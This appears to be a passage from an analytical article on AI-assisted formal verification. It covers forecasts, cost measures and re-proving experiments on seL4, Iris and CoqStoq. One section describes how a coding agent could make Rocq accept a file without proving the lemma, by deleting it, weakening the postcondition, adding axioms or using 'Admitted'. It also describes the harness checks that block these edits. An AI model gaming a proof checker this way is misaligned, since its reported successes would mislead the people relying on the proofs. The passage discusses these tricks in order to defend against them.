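Wayne finds that the properties in almost every AI-written specification he sees are obvious ones, whereas formal methods are most valuable for finding faults that arise from concurrency or from events several steps apart. He and a client could not get Claude to write a good liveness property, which says that something must eventually happen. Cheng Huang, an expert, did get an AI to write the demanding property that a read never returns data older than the last committed version. Wayne suspects that Huang's expertise helped, or that the AI benefited from an existing specification in another language.

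Kleppmann foresaw that AI might lose subtleties when translating between formal and natural language, but thought the risk was manageable. A specification that rules out nothing is a more serious failure. Congdon, another early respondent to Kleppmann, adds that people can't usefully review an AI-written specification unless they know the proof system well enough to find the holes.

Wayne wrote in March 2026 that his article might be "laughably obsolete by June". That autumn, Gerwin Klein and June Andronick, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run Proofcraft, still warned that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software packages. A couple of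 short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the code to be correct. None of these specialists measured how often AI-written specifications fail.

Wayne suggests judging progress by whether AI cuts the practice someone needs from 80 hours to 20, or only to 75. Researchers could test this by giving programmers 20 hours of training and an AI assistant, asking them to specify programs with planted faults, and counting how many faults their specifications expose. A high count would support Kleppmann's view, while many empty specifications would support Wayne's.

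### Culture as the last obstacle

Kleppmann suspects that the limiting factor will "soon" be the culture change needed for people to realise that verification has become practical. Nobody can test this properly until his technical premises hold. His prediction would be right if teams that lose money through bugs ignored cheap tools that need no specialist, and wrong if teams adopted the tools as soon as they became cheap, or tried them and gave up because they could not write specifications.

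The early signs do not suggest much resistance. Wayne found the word "Claude" in 4% of all TLA+ specifications on GitHub, and infers that people were interested in formal methods all along but lacked the skills. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wrote in November that AI had already made verification mainstream, citing the growing number of start-ups and the prominent developers who talk about it. But Keles does not have much confidence in a system just because he hears it is formally verified, since people mean very different things by the term. The consultancy Thoughtworks is more cautious about TLA+. It says coding agents have made the language cheaper to use and more valuable, but its *Formal verification* places it under "Assess", the label for technologies worth exploring but not yet ready for a stronger recommendation.

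### De Moura and platform readiness

De Moura makes a stronger claim about the technology than Kleppmann does. He wrote in a February 2026 essay that the barrier to verified software "is no longer AI capability. It is platform readiness." He uses "platform" to mean the proof assistant with its libraries and tools. His main evidence is that Claude, with no special training in proof, converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompression restores the original data. He repeated the claim in slides for the project to verify Signal.

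One success cannot show that AI capability is no longer a barrier. De Moura himself calls zlib simpler than a database engine or a distributed system. He also says in the essay that AI cannot yet prove the correctness of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote.

De Moura also has an interest in the conclusion. He created Lean and leads the Lean FRO, a nonprofit with 20 engineers that he and Sebastian Ullrich launched in August 2023. The platform he calls for closely resembles Lean. It should be both a programming language and a proof assistant, with a small proof checker that has independent reimplementations, a very large library of proofs, open source code, and an interface that shows the AI what remains to be proved after each step. He rejects tools whose solver returns only pass or fail, because these give an AI nothing to learn from and their proofs often break when the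 solver changes. This is a reasonable technical criticism of automated verifiers, which compete with Lean. He adds that the mission will have succeeded even if something better replaces Lean.

Researchers could test his claim by giving one model the same programs to verify on a basic platform and on a well-equipped one, then giving an older and a newer model the same programs on a single platform. If capability is no longer the barrier, changing the platform should affect the results much more than changing the model. The informal evidence is mixed. Partway through his experiment, Dodds installed a tool that lets the agent query the state of a proof, and the agent became noticeably better. But *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes large differences between models that used the same proof assistant, Rocq. A few months before its author's first success, commercial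 models could not handle complex proofs at all. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days, and GPT-5.4 was considerably more effective at extending it. Anthropic's work on the 123 libraries also used Rocq, and Keles says Claude wrote a billion lines for it, so an AI evidently does not need Lean to write proofs on a large scale.

De Moura expects developers to rebuild critical software layer by layer, starting with cryptography and going on to core libraries, storage engines, protocols and compilers. He considers it a question of when, but gives no date. He says verified code could cut certification in aerospace and medicine from years to weeks. People would still do the specification and design. To make specification easier, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one, with the AI proving that both give the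 same results. Division by repeated subtraction, for example, could specify a much faster division routine. Such a specification covers only results, so it cannot express another requirement he discusses, that a cryptographic program's running time must reveal nothing about the secret key.

He also expects verified components to fit together without errors, which would make verification's advantage over testing grow with the size of the system. Heiser's experience with seL4 suggests that combining components will be hardest when they depend heavily on one another. One could test the prediction by measuring how much new proof is needed to combine verified components.

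### From years to hours or days

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, helped develop the solvers that automated verifiers rely on, and in 2026 he became co-chief executive of the start-up &Truth. Metz (2026), a *New York Times* reporter, writes that experts need years to verify software by hand and that &Truth and others are building AI systems that could do it "in hours or days". That phrase is Metz's, and Barrett's quoted statements are more general. He says that something is now possible that was not possible before, and that the formal methods that worked in mathematics can also verify software. Metz adds that software is messier than mathematics, that training AI to verify it is significantly harder, and that someone must first write the specification.

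*High Voltage*, Galois' page about its critical infrastructure project with the company Math, Inc., says that AI can compress verification "from person-years to person-days". That roughly 220-fold reduction would turn seL4's 20 person-years into 20 person-days. Galois concedes that it has not yet shown this at scale.

Galois counts human labour, whereas "hours or days" could mean the time that passes while thousands of agents work in parallel, however much computing they use. It could also leave out the weeks people spent on the specification beforehand. A fair test would measure time from the start of work on the specification, count both labour and computing, and use a system for which someone had estimated the manual effort in advance.

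### Dates, human roles and interests

| Forecaster | Timing | Scope | Work left to people | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodds, 2025 | "soon", if the trend in AI continues | Proofs in general | For now, managing the agent and auditing definitions | Works for Galois, which has verification projects to promote |
| Kleppmann, Dec. 2025 | "next few years" for full automation | Mainstream software | Specifications | His post promotes no verification product |
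| De Moura, Feb. 2026 | No date; AI already capable enough | Critical software first, then any project where bugs are expensive | Specifications, models and design | Leads Lean's development |
| Barrett, late 2026 | No date; possible now | Software in general | Specifications, according to Metz | Co-founder of &Truth |

Kleppmann's forecast is the only one here with anything like a deadline. It is also the easiest to refute, because it predicts full automation. Dodds described the weaknesses of 2025's agents in detail but still expected theorem proving to become "cheap, abundant, and automatic". By April 2026 he was asking what would follow. In *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* (2026), he announced a lecture on the subject and suggested that AI may soon be better at mathematics than any human expert.

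The doubters have financial interests too. Wayne says the need for expertise is good for his livelihood, and Proofcraft and Runtime Verification, the company that published Tolmach and Klaus's article, both sell the expertise they expect to remain scarce. Kleppmann, who has no such business to defend in his post, also expects the main difficulty to move to specifications, but he disagrees with the doubters about how much that difficulty will cost.

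## How to measure whether verification has become cheaper

The forecasters use different measures. Galois counts person-days, Metz's "hours or days" may mean elapsed time, and Tegmark reports success rates. The result of a single experiment can also vary greatly with the unit. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a small language model, trained for the task, to search for proofs of theorems from seL4. The system proved 77.6% of the theorems, but those theorems account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. The paper's totals imply that the human proofs averaged about 3 lines for the theorems the system proved and about 18 for the rest. Of the 393 theorems with human proofs longer than 10 lines, the system proved around 20%.

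| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lemmas proved | Lemmas proved ÷ lemmas attempted | Difficulty: a one-line lemma counts as much as a central invariant |
| Share of human proof lines covered | Lines in the human proofs of the lemmas AI proved ÷ all human proof lines | The work of finding the lemmas |
| Money per proved lemma | Spending ÷ lemmas proved | Lemmas that remain unproved, and usually people's time |
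| Human hours per verified line | Hours of work ÷ lines of code | Computing, people's skill, and how much the proof establishes |
| Elapsed time | Start of work to accepted proof | How many people and machines worked in parallel |
| Total cost per system | All labour and computing, including specification and models | Which part of the cost fell |
| Yearly upkeep | Cost of keeping the proof valid for a year | How much the software changed that year |

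### Shares of lemmas and lines

Neither share includes the work of finding out what to prove, because He and colleagues gave their system theorems that the seL4 team had already stated.

The same paper estimates how much labour the system could save an expert who works alongside it. The system was given the opening lines of each human proof and attempted the rest, and the average estimated saving was 71.1%. This figure is hard to interpret because it weights short and long proofs equally and assumes that an expert's time is proportional to the number of lines. The printed formula also multiplies by the share of lines the expert supplied, but a measure of savings should use the share left to the system.

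The number of lines in a proof was a reasonable proxy for labour as long as people wrote them. Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) found a strong linear relationship between person-weeks and lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4. An AI can add a thousand lines to a proof without adding a person-week of work, so the length of an AI-written proof is not evidence of how much it cost to produce.

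The ratio of proof to code is an even worse measure. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, lists the sizes of several verified systems. CertiKOS, another verified kernel, looks more economical than seL4 in lines of proof per line of code (15 against 19), but it has twice as many lines of proof per line of specification (68 against 34). Heiser has an interest in seL4's reputation, but readers can recalculate the ratios from the sizes he lists.

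### Hours of work and elapsed time

Hours of human work are closer to what a project pays for, but they depend on who does the work. *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (2020) estimates that encoding one security specification and proving its 523 obligations takes between 40 and 120 hours, depending on the engineer's experience. If a project takes a third as long with an AI tool, the reason may therefore be a more experienced engineer rather than the tool.

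In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, the mathematician Cook estimates that people would need 132,800 person-hours to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper. He compares this with the 17 hours OpenAI took to verify its proof in Lean and concludes that the cost fell by four orders of magnitude. But the 17 hours are elapsed time, which does not show how much computing OpenAI used. The estimate for people is also uncertain, because Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of a textbook.

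Better records would settle some of these questions. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017), Klein, Andronick and colleagues could not work out the proof effort for individual kernel functions because nobody had recorded which proofs each engineer was working on. They suggest that new projects record this. *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) offers managers ways to estimate proof effort without data from a similar earlier project. A project that uses AI should also record how much computing it used on each lemma and how long people took to redirect the agent and read its definitions.

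### Expected cost per success

An agent may fail at a lemma once and succeed on the next attempt, so the price of an attempt is not the price of a proof. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the average price of a correct result as

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

If each attempt by a model costs $10 and one in four succeeds, a proof costs $40 on average. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore also estimate what a human expert would charge, and use the lower figure.

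A team can also try the AI once and pay a specialist if it fails. The expected cost is *C* + (1 − *R*)·*H*, where *C* is the cost of the attempt, *R* is its success rate and *H* is the specialist's fee. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds a quarter of the time, and the specialist charges $1,000, the expected cost is $760. Making the attempt free would save $10, while doubling its success rate would save $250.

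The formula for cost per success assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful for hard proofs, since an agent that lacks the key idea may keep failing for the same reason, as Dodds's did. The cost also has to be calculated separately for each lemma, because a verified system needs all of its lemmas. Suppose a system needs two, each attempt costs $10, and the model succeeds in 90% of attempts at one lemma and 1% of attempts at the other. The expected costs are about $11 and $1,000, or $1,011 in total. Using the average success rate of 45.5% for both lemmas would give a total of only $44.

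Researchers disagree about whether failed runs should count toward the cost. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares coding agents, calculates cost only from completed runs and reports the completion rate separately, on the grounds that an average over successes and failures describes neither. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) divides the tokens from all runs by the number of solved tasks, because users pay for every run. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and charge for use.) Separate figures are useful for diagnosing an agent, but the cost of a verified system has to include failed runs, since nobody knows in advance which runs will succeed.

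Leaving out failed runs can change the result considerably, because they tend to be expensive. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested agents on bugs that need changes in several places, failed attempts cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones. These were ordinary programming tasks, but leaving out failures also lowered the reported cost of proofs in Xu, Ong and colleagues' *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026). They report an average of $32 per case for an agent from Amazon, counting only the 15 of 31 cases that it solved. The whole run cost more than $1,500, or more than $100 per success.

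### Means, medians and prices

A few very hard proofs can account for most of the cost. In the seL4 experiment by He and colleagues, successful proofs took 139.1 minutes on average, but 58.4% took no more than 10 minutes, so the mean was at least 13 times the median. The median describes a typical lemma, but a budget depends on the mean, because multiplying it by the number of lemmas gives the total. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) makes the same point about coding agents and recommends counting the few most expensive runs as well as the failures.

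Proof lengths are uneven too. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports 1,054 accepted proof files, with a median of 104 lines and a mean of about 138. The longest has 1,167 lines, for a program of only 55. These figures exclude the problems that were too hard, since they cover only accepted proofs. A single run is also a poor guide to the cost of a hard task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive programming problems varied most in cost from one run to the next.

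The price a user pays may differ from the cost of the computing. A subscription charges a flat fee for any amount of use within the plan's limits, so the provider can cover the cost of heavy users with income from light ones or accept a loss. Xu and colleagues ran their own agent on $600 worth of subscriptions, which they say substantially discount the normal price per token. They had to pay the normal price for Amazon's agent, and they limited its budget to $3,000. A forecast based on subscription bills would fail if the provider raised the fee or tightened the limits.

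Normal token prices are a better basis for comparison, but they also depend on billing details, such as the discount providers give for input they have recently processed and stored. On one set of mathematics problems, Amazon's agent cost 17.9 times as much as the one built by Xu and colleagues, but only 4.7 times as much once they assumed that both agents benefited equally from this discount. A low price per token also doesn't guarantee a low price per task. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), the model with the lowest token price was also the weakest, and it needed the most calls and the most time.

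Xu and colleagues estimate that proving seL4 with AI would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. They multiply $12.60, another agent's average cost per benchmark problem, by the roughly 70,000 proof goals in seL4 and the 140,000 in its full history. By comparison, the original kernel comes to about $3.1 million at the 2014 figure of $362 per line. The AI estimate covers only computing and assumes that kernel proofs are as easy as the benchmark problems, that the agent eventually proves every goal, and that somebody has already stated the goals.

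### When only part of the cost falls

Suppose proof makes up a share *p* of a project's cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, while everything else costs the same as before. As a fraction of the old cost,

new cost = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*.

However large *k* becomes, the new cost cannot fall below 1 − *p*. Engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a computer speeds up when only one of its parts gets faster.

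The table applies the formula to an invented project with a total cost of 100, in which "proof" includes checking time.

| Part | Before AI | Proofs 100 times cheaper | Everything but the specification 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Models and tools | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Proof | 60 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Upkeep | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **40.6** | **19** |

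Making proofs 100 times cheaper reduces the total cost by a factor of about 2.5, and making them free would reduce it by about the same factor. Making everything except the specification ten times cheaper reduces it by a factor of about 5.3. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* puts the cost gap between seL4 and good conventional engineering of embedded systems at about a factor of five. If the invented project started with the same gap, cheap proofs alone would leave it about twice as expensive as conventional software.

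For seL4, how much effort could be saved by eliminating the proof work depends on what the total includes. The kernel-specific proof took 11 of the 22.2 person-years spent on design, programming and verification, so eliminating it would have cut the total roughly in half. A team that already had all the frameworks and tools would need only 13.2 person-years, 83% of them for proof, so eliminating the proof work could cut the total by up to a factor of six. Neither total includes maintenance.

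The formula also assumes that the other costs stay the same. They could fall, for example if failed proof attempts expose errors in the specification earlier, or rise because people have to audit AI-written definitions.

Upkeep is easy to underestimate because it recurs. If the 10 in the invented project covers one year of upkeep, ten years cost 100, which is more than all the other parts together and brings the total to 190. Making proofs 100 times cheaper reduces that total only to 130.6 if upkeep stays the same. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who thought that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if someone could guarantee that it would not change. A yearly upkeep cost also means little without a record of the changes made, because the effort varied widely between changes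 to seL4.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

The difficulty of a proof depends more on the property being proved than on the amount of code. Heiser's example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. A proof that the output has the right length and is in ascending order would still allow a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. Also proving that every number in the output occurs in the input would still allow a function that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. Full correctness also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each added requirement makes the proof harder, even though the code stays the same, so verification will look cheap if an AI proves only the weakest version.

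Proofs can also differ in what they assume. Many automated verifiers let a programmer add statements that the tool assumes without proof, and if one of these is "false", the tool accepts everything after it. Brugger, Keusch and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of progress that accounts for such gaps in *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects*. It combines the share of the program's statements that the proofs depend on with the average share of each proof's supporting facts that are not bare assumptions. They tested it on real code, including a verified Internet router.

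Such a score would make claims of success easier to compare, but a perfect score would not guarantee a good specification. The division program would get full coverage even with the faulty postcondition that omits *r* < *b*, because the proof would still depend on every statement.

The code being compared should be similar in size and structure. Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's size draws on Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), who found a quadratic relationship between the size of individual statements and the length of their proofs. The newsletter A Strange Attractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, also applies the rule to whole systems, starting from seL4. On this assumption, an AI that makes people *k* times faster lets them verify a system only √*k* times as large with the same effort. The author estimates that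 a major effort could verify about 500,000 lines of code with a tenfold speed-up and about a million with a hundredfold one, but acknowledges that the estimate is based on a single system and leaves out the work of writing specifications.

There is little evidence for such a law at the level of whole systems. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* says that researchers have not yet shown that the size of a lemma's statement corresponds to the size of a system's specification. It also cites a later study in which the pattern held for only about 50 of some 200 collections of proofs, although software verification was well represented among them. Even this limited evidence is reason enough not to compare the price per line of a small library with that of a kernel.

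Cheap successes are more likely to become public than abandoned attempts. If ten teams each spend the same amount and only one produces a verified system, the expected cost of a verified system is ten times what that team reports.

Finally, the test should use proofs that the AI was not trained on. The seL4 proofs are public, so a language model may have been trained on them. He and colleagues compared their system's proofs with the human ones and found little similarity, especially for long proofs. This makes verbatim copying unlikely, but a model could still have learned which lemmas are useful. Their system proved 79.8% of a random sample of theorems and 69.8% of theorems from parts of seL4 that they had kept out of their own training data. Those parts were also harder, so the difference does not show how much familiarity helped. A program written after the model's training ended would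 be a better test.

### Checklist

1. **Property:** Does the proof establish the same property as the human proof or estimate on the other side of the comparison?
2. **Trusted base:** Does it rely on the same assumptions, tools and unverified code?
3. **Code:** Are the programs similar in size and interdependence, and did both projects start with similar libraries?
4. **People:** Do the figures include experts' time for specification, guidance and audits?
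5. **Computing:** Do they include failed attempts, at normal token prices?
6. **Failures:** Do they include unproved lemmas and abandoned projects?
7. **Novelty:** Were the program and its proofs absent from the AI's training data?
8. **Total:** Do the figures cover the whole system and at least a year of upkeep?

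## Experiments that delete existing proofs and ask AI to rebuild them

Projects such as seL4 contain thousands of lemmas that people have already proved, so researchers can use them to test how much of that work AI could have done. In a re-proving experiment, they delete a human proof, keep the statement, and ask an AI for a new proof that the proof checker accepts. For the division program, they might keep the lemma that each pass of the loop preserves the invariant and delete the algebra that proves it. The AI can usually read the definitions and the earlier lemmas.

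The proof checker verifies each rebuilt proof automatically, so one experiment can cover thousands of lemmas. The length of the deleted proof gives a rough idea of how hard each lemma is. Success rates from different experiments are hard to compare because the rules vary a lot. Some experiments allow one attempt and others hundreds, some show the AI its errors, and some tell it which lemmas the human proof used.

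### Early systems for Rocq

The best-known language-model systems of 2024 and 2025 rebuilt fewer than half of the Rocq proofs they attempted, according to a comparison in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026). COPRA (2024) proved 48.3% of 118 theorems from the CompCert compiler. PALM (2024) proved 40.4% of 10,842 theorems from CoqGym, a collection of open-source projects, and Rango (2025) proved 32.0% of 10,396 theorems from a newer collection, CoqStoq. Each system was tested on different theorems, so the falling percentages do not mean that the systems got worse.

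All three systems made the model follow a fixed procedure. COPRA prompted it for one tactic at a time and backtracked when the proof got stuck. Rango also worked tactic by tactic, but before each step it searched the same project for lemmas and proofs that resembled the current goal. PALM had the model write a whole proof and then applied rules to repair common mistakes, such as a reference to a lemma that does not exist. If the procedure did not retrieve a lemma the proof needed, the model had little chance of using it.

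Most of the theorems were also fairly easy. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 92% of the human proofs in these collections have 30 steps or fewer. They point out that a system could improve on Rango's 32% to reach about 70% and still fail on many of the long proofs.

Zhou and colleagues also reran PALM with DeepSeek-v4-flash, an inexpensive model from 2026. PALM proved 65.6% of 93 CoqStoq theorems, with up to 40 attempts at each. Their own agent, RAIN, proved 90.3% of the 93 with the same model and a single attempt at each. RAIN can search the whole project for useful lemmas and rewrite its proof after an error. Since the model was the same, the gap of almost 25 percentage points must come from how the two systems use it.

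### Two studies of seL4

seL4's proofs are a harder test because they rely on thousands of specialised lemmas and on tactics its developers wrote for the project. In early 2026, two groups trained small language models on some of these proofs and tested the models on others.

He and colleagues built the system mentioned earlier, which proved 77.6% of its test theorems, or 36.2% when measured by lines of human proof. It proved only about 20% of the theorems with proofs longer than 10 lines. The paper also reports 2,167 successes and 692 failures, which would make the overall rate 75.8%. The system builds a proof one step at a time. For each promising intermediate goal, the model suggests 128 next steps, and Isabelle tries them. Simple rules repair some of the steps Isabelle rejects, for example by replacing an unknown lemma with one that has a similar name. Other tools discard goals that duplicate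 earlier ones or have a counterexample, and the search continues from the remaining goals the model rates highest. For one theorem about adding machine words, the model suggested 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates, and more than half of the rest led to false goals.

If the search fails, the system passes the best remaining goals to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends goals to automatic solvers. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the theorems, so much of the system's 77.6% did not require a language model.

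The failures were mostly long proofs that the search could not finish. Of the failed runs whose search depth He and colleagues recorded, 96% got at least 11 steps into a proof before running out of attempts. In another set of failures, about 61% of all errors were references to lemmas, tactics or constants that did not exist where the model tried to use them. He and colleagues also gave two general-purpose models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, a theorem with a three-step human proof. Both invented lemmas and misused one of seL4's tactics, and several rounds of error messages did not help.

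AutoReal, the system in the other seL4 study, proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 51.67%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, took about four-fifths of these theorems from files the seL4 project lists as important. The rest came from a file they chose because the listed files in its category contained no theorems. The model writes each proof in one go, explaining each step, without feedback from Isabelle. A theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted any of up to 256 attempts. The success rate was 37.12% with five attempts. Doubling the attempts from 128 to 256 raised it by less than two percentage points, so further attempts would probably have added little.

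AutoReal's result is less impressive than it sounds, because its 341 successful proofs contain only 670 steps, about two each, and the model received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. On a subset of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 24 without this information and 57 with it. An engineer proving something new has no such list, and choosing the right lemmas is a large part of the work. Ahn and colleagues also found that the choice of material matters. They gave older models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, fragments of other proofs in which the goals had developed in a similar way, and improved on earlier methods by up to 26 percentage points on seL4 theorems.

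### Aria and the Iris library

In July 2026 Kan and colleagues reported that an ordinary coding agent had rebuilt every proof they gave it. Their system, Aria, uses Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, with no further training and no built-in proof strategy. The main test was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Proofs in Iris have to account for every way the threads can interleave, and Kan and colleagues say a single lemma can take an expert hours or even days.

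Aria surrounds the agent with a harness, a program that runs the proof checker, returns errors and enforces rules. It works as follows:

1. A control program finds the lemmas that need a proof and gives them to the agent one at a time.
2. The agent reads the source file, chooses its own approach and writes a complete proof into the file.
3. The harness runs Rocq on the file step by step. If a step fails, the harness returns the line number, the error message and the goal that was still open at that point. It also stops any tactic that runs for more than 300 seconds, because a tactic stuck in an endless loop would never produce an error message.
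4. The agent revises the proof and tries again, up to 30 times. Its earlier attempts and their errors remain in its context, which makes it less likely to repeat them.
5. Once Rocq accepts the proof, another agent spends up to two rounds improving its style, and the harness checks each new version.

Suppose the agent has to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and it mistakenly uses P to prove Q. The harness identifies the faulty tactic and shows that Q is still unproved, so the agent can correct that step.

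Aria rebuilt all 4,257 proofs in the four core parts of Iris. It succeeded on the first attempt for 79.2% of the lemmas, and the most difficult one took 28 retries. The run used about 380 hours of model time, averaging 321 seconds per lemma, and the slowest lemma took 4.7 hours. Nobody intervened after the run started.

Kan and colleagues then tried two other Rocq projects. Aria rebuilt all 217 proofs taken from RustBelt, which uses Iris to show that parts of Rust's standard library are safe. These proofs took an average of 706 seconds each, more than twice as long as in the previous project. Aria also rebuilt all 318 proofs in reglang, a library about regular languages. Earlier language-model provers had proved only about one in eight of these theorems. This comparison is the clearest measure of progress since 2025 because the theorems are the same, although both the models and the methods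 had changed.

Aria proved 72 lemmas in Lean from parts of Iris that nobody had yet ported from Rocq. This took less than two hours, and no lemma needed more than one retry.

| System | Date | Source of the theorems | Theorems | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPRA | 2024 | CompCert | 118 | 48.3% |
| PALM | 2024 | CoqGym | 10,842 | 40.4% |
| Rango | 2025 | CoqStoq | 10,396 | 32.0% |
| AutoReal | Early 2026 | seL4 | 660 | 51.7% |
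| System by He and colleagues | Early 2026 | seL4 | About 2,800 | 77.6% |
| Aria | July 2026 | Iris, RustBelt and reglang | 4,792 | 100% |
| RAIN | October 2026 | CoqStoq (sample) | 100 | 91% in one run |

Aria's result does not show how much labour the agent would have saved, because nobody recorded how long the original Iris proofs took to write. Kan and colleagues give no price per proof because they used a flat-rate subscription. The agent also had help from nearby proofs. Its logs show that it often looked for a similar lemma and adapted that lemma's proof. The paper does not make clear whether people or Aria had written those nearby proofs.

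### Why the harness must protect the lemma

A proof checker checks only the file it receives. A coding agent can edit that file freely, so it can get Rocq to accept the file without proving the lemma. It might delete the lemma, add an assumption that makes the lemma trivial, or declare the goal to be an axiom. It might also end the proof with "Admitted", which tells Rocq to accept a statement without proof. For the division program, it could drop the requirement *r* < *b* from the postcondition and then prove the rest.

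The retry loop increases this risk, because it ends as soon as the harness accepts a file. Aria's harness therefore rejects any edit that introduces "Admitted" or an axiom that assumes the goal. After each turn, it also checks that the agent has not removed or altered any lemma it was supposed to prove. Zhou and colleagues apply similar rules to RAIN and the agents they test it against. They compare the theorem before and after the run, look for commands that skip a proof, and reject new axioms anywhere in the project.

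A strict harness would protect the definitions a theorem uses as well as its wording, since an agent could change the theorem's meaning by editing a definition.

Checking the result is easier in a re-proving experiment than in a new project. The experiment starts with a statement that people wrote and proved, so the harness can compare the result with it. If an agent writes its own lemmas and definitions, a person has to decide whether they are the right ones.

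### What a rebuilt proof costs

Zhou and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on cost. In one run with DeepSeek-v4-flash, RAIN proved 91 of 100 theorems that they had picked at random from CoqStoq. They later ran it ten times on each theorem and compared it with Claude Code using the same model. On the 93 theorems that both agents proved at least once, an attempt by RAIN cost an average of $0.0142 and one by Claude Code $0.0277. (With the more expensive GPT-5.4, an attempt by RAIN cost about $0.52.)

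RAIN saves money partly by giving the model better error reports. Rocq's ordinary error messages often leave out the current goal and the available assumptions, and Rocq stops at the first error. RAIN adds the missing information and temporarily skips the faulty part of the proof so that it can also report up to two later errors. With both features, RAIN cost 25.6% less than without them, while the number of theorems it solved at least once in ten runs rose only from 92 to 95.

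The average of 1.4 cents excludes theorems that either agent never proved, and a few theorems cost far more than the rest. Across all 100 theorems in the first run, RAIN used a mean of 3.05 million tokens per theorem but a median of 403,000.

RAIN was also much less reliable on theorems with long proofs. It succeeded in 95.7% of its attempts when the human proof had at most thirty steps, and in 51.8% when it had more. The second figure is uncertain because only 11 theorems had proofs that long. In ten runs, RAIN proved nine of them at least once and never proved the other two. It succeeded in about 63% of its attempts at the nine, so a few retries would usually be enough for those.

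Harder goals can cost hundreds of times as much as RAIN's average. Xu and colleagues compared Amazon's Isabelle agent with their own, AoA, on goals that a verification tool had generated from programs. They did not delete any human proofs, so this was not a re-proving experiment. With Claude Opus 4.8, AoA proved 29 of 31 goals, including all 15 that Amazon's agent proved. On those 15, AoA cost an average of $3.60. Amazon's agent cost an average of $32.00, or $8.10 if it had received the discount for repeated input that AoA did.

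The saving comes mainly from how AoA represents a proof. Amazon's agent edits a text file, and each edit can shift the lines below it, so the agent must repeatedly find its place again and query Isabelle for the remaining goals. AoA stores the proof as a tree that shows each step with the goals it leaves open. On the 15 shared goals, AoA needed about 37 tool calls on average, compared with 239 for Amazon's agent.

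The 29 goals that AoA proved cost an average of $13.90 each. The 14 that only AoA proved must therefore have cost about $25 each, seven times as much as the goals both agents proved.

The estimated cost of a whole project therefore depends heavily on which goals are used to calculate the average cost per goal. At RAIN's average of $0.0142, proving the roughly 70,000 goals in seL4 would cost about $1,000. Xu and colleagues' estimate, which uses another agent's prices, starts at $0.9 million, though neither figure is a realistic price for verifying seL4.

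Costs are also low for small programs in automated verifiers. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report an average of $0.04 per task for Rust programs in Verus. Their system receives a program with its specification and has to supply the invariants and other hints. When a proof fails, the language model writes a small search problem, and a solver looks for specific values that reveal the mistake. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, it found a failure with the list −1, −1 and a current maximum of 0. This example is much easier to learn from than Verus's own output, a log of 3,130 lines. The task is in one respect harder than rebuilding a lemma's proof, because the AI has to find the invariants itself, but many of the programs are very short.

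### Did the models remember the proofs?

Like seL4, CompCert and Iris are public, so their proofs may also be in a model's training data. Kan and colleagues ran Aria without Internet access or the project's version history, so the agent could not look up the original proofs, but the model could still have reproduced them from its training data.

Several of the studies compare the new proofs with the old ones. Kan and colleagues say that Aria's proofs differ from the originals, except for trivial one-line proofs, but give no figures. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.55% of AutoReal's successful proofs differed from the human ones. This is weak evidence, because even a small change makes two proofs different.

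He and colleagues give a more convincing example. The human proof of one theorem about memory faults is a single line that relies on several specialised lemmas. Their system wrote a 29-step proof that used none of those lemmas. It clearly did not copy the human proof, though it may have learned useful ideas from other published proofs.

The model may have learned the arguments for the 72 Lean lemmas from the corresponding Rocq proofs, which were public, and translated them into Lean. Kan and colleagues argue that the model cannot have learned these proofs because they had never existed in Lean, but that does not rule out translation from Rocq.

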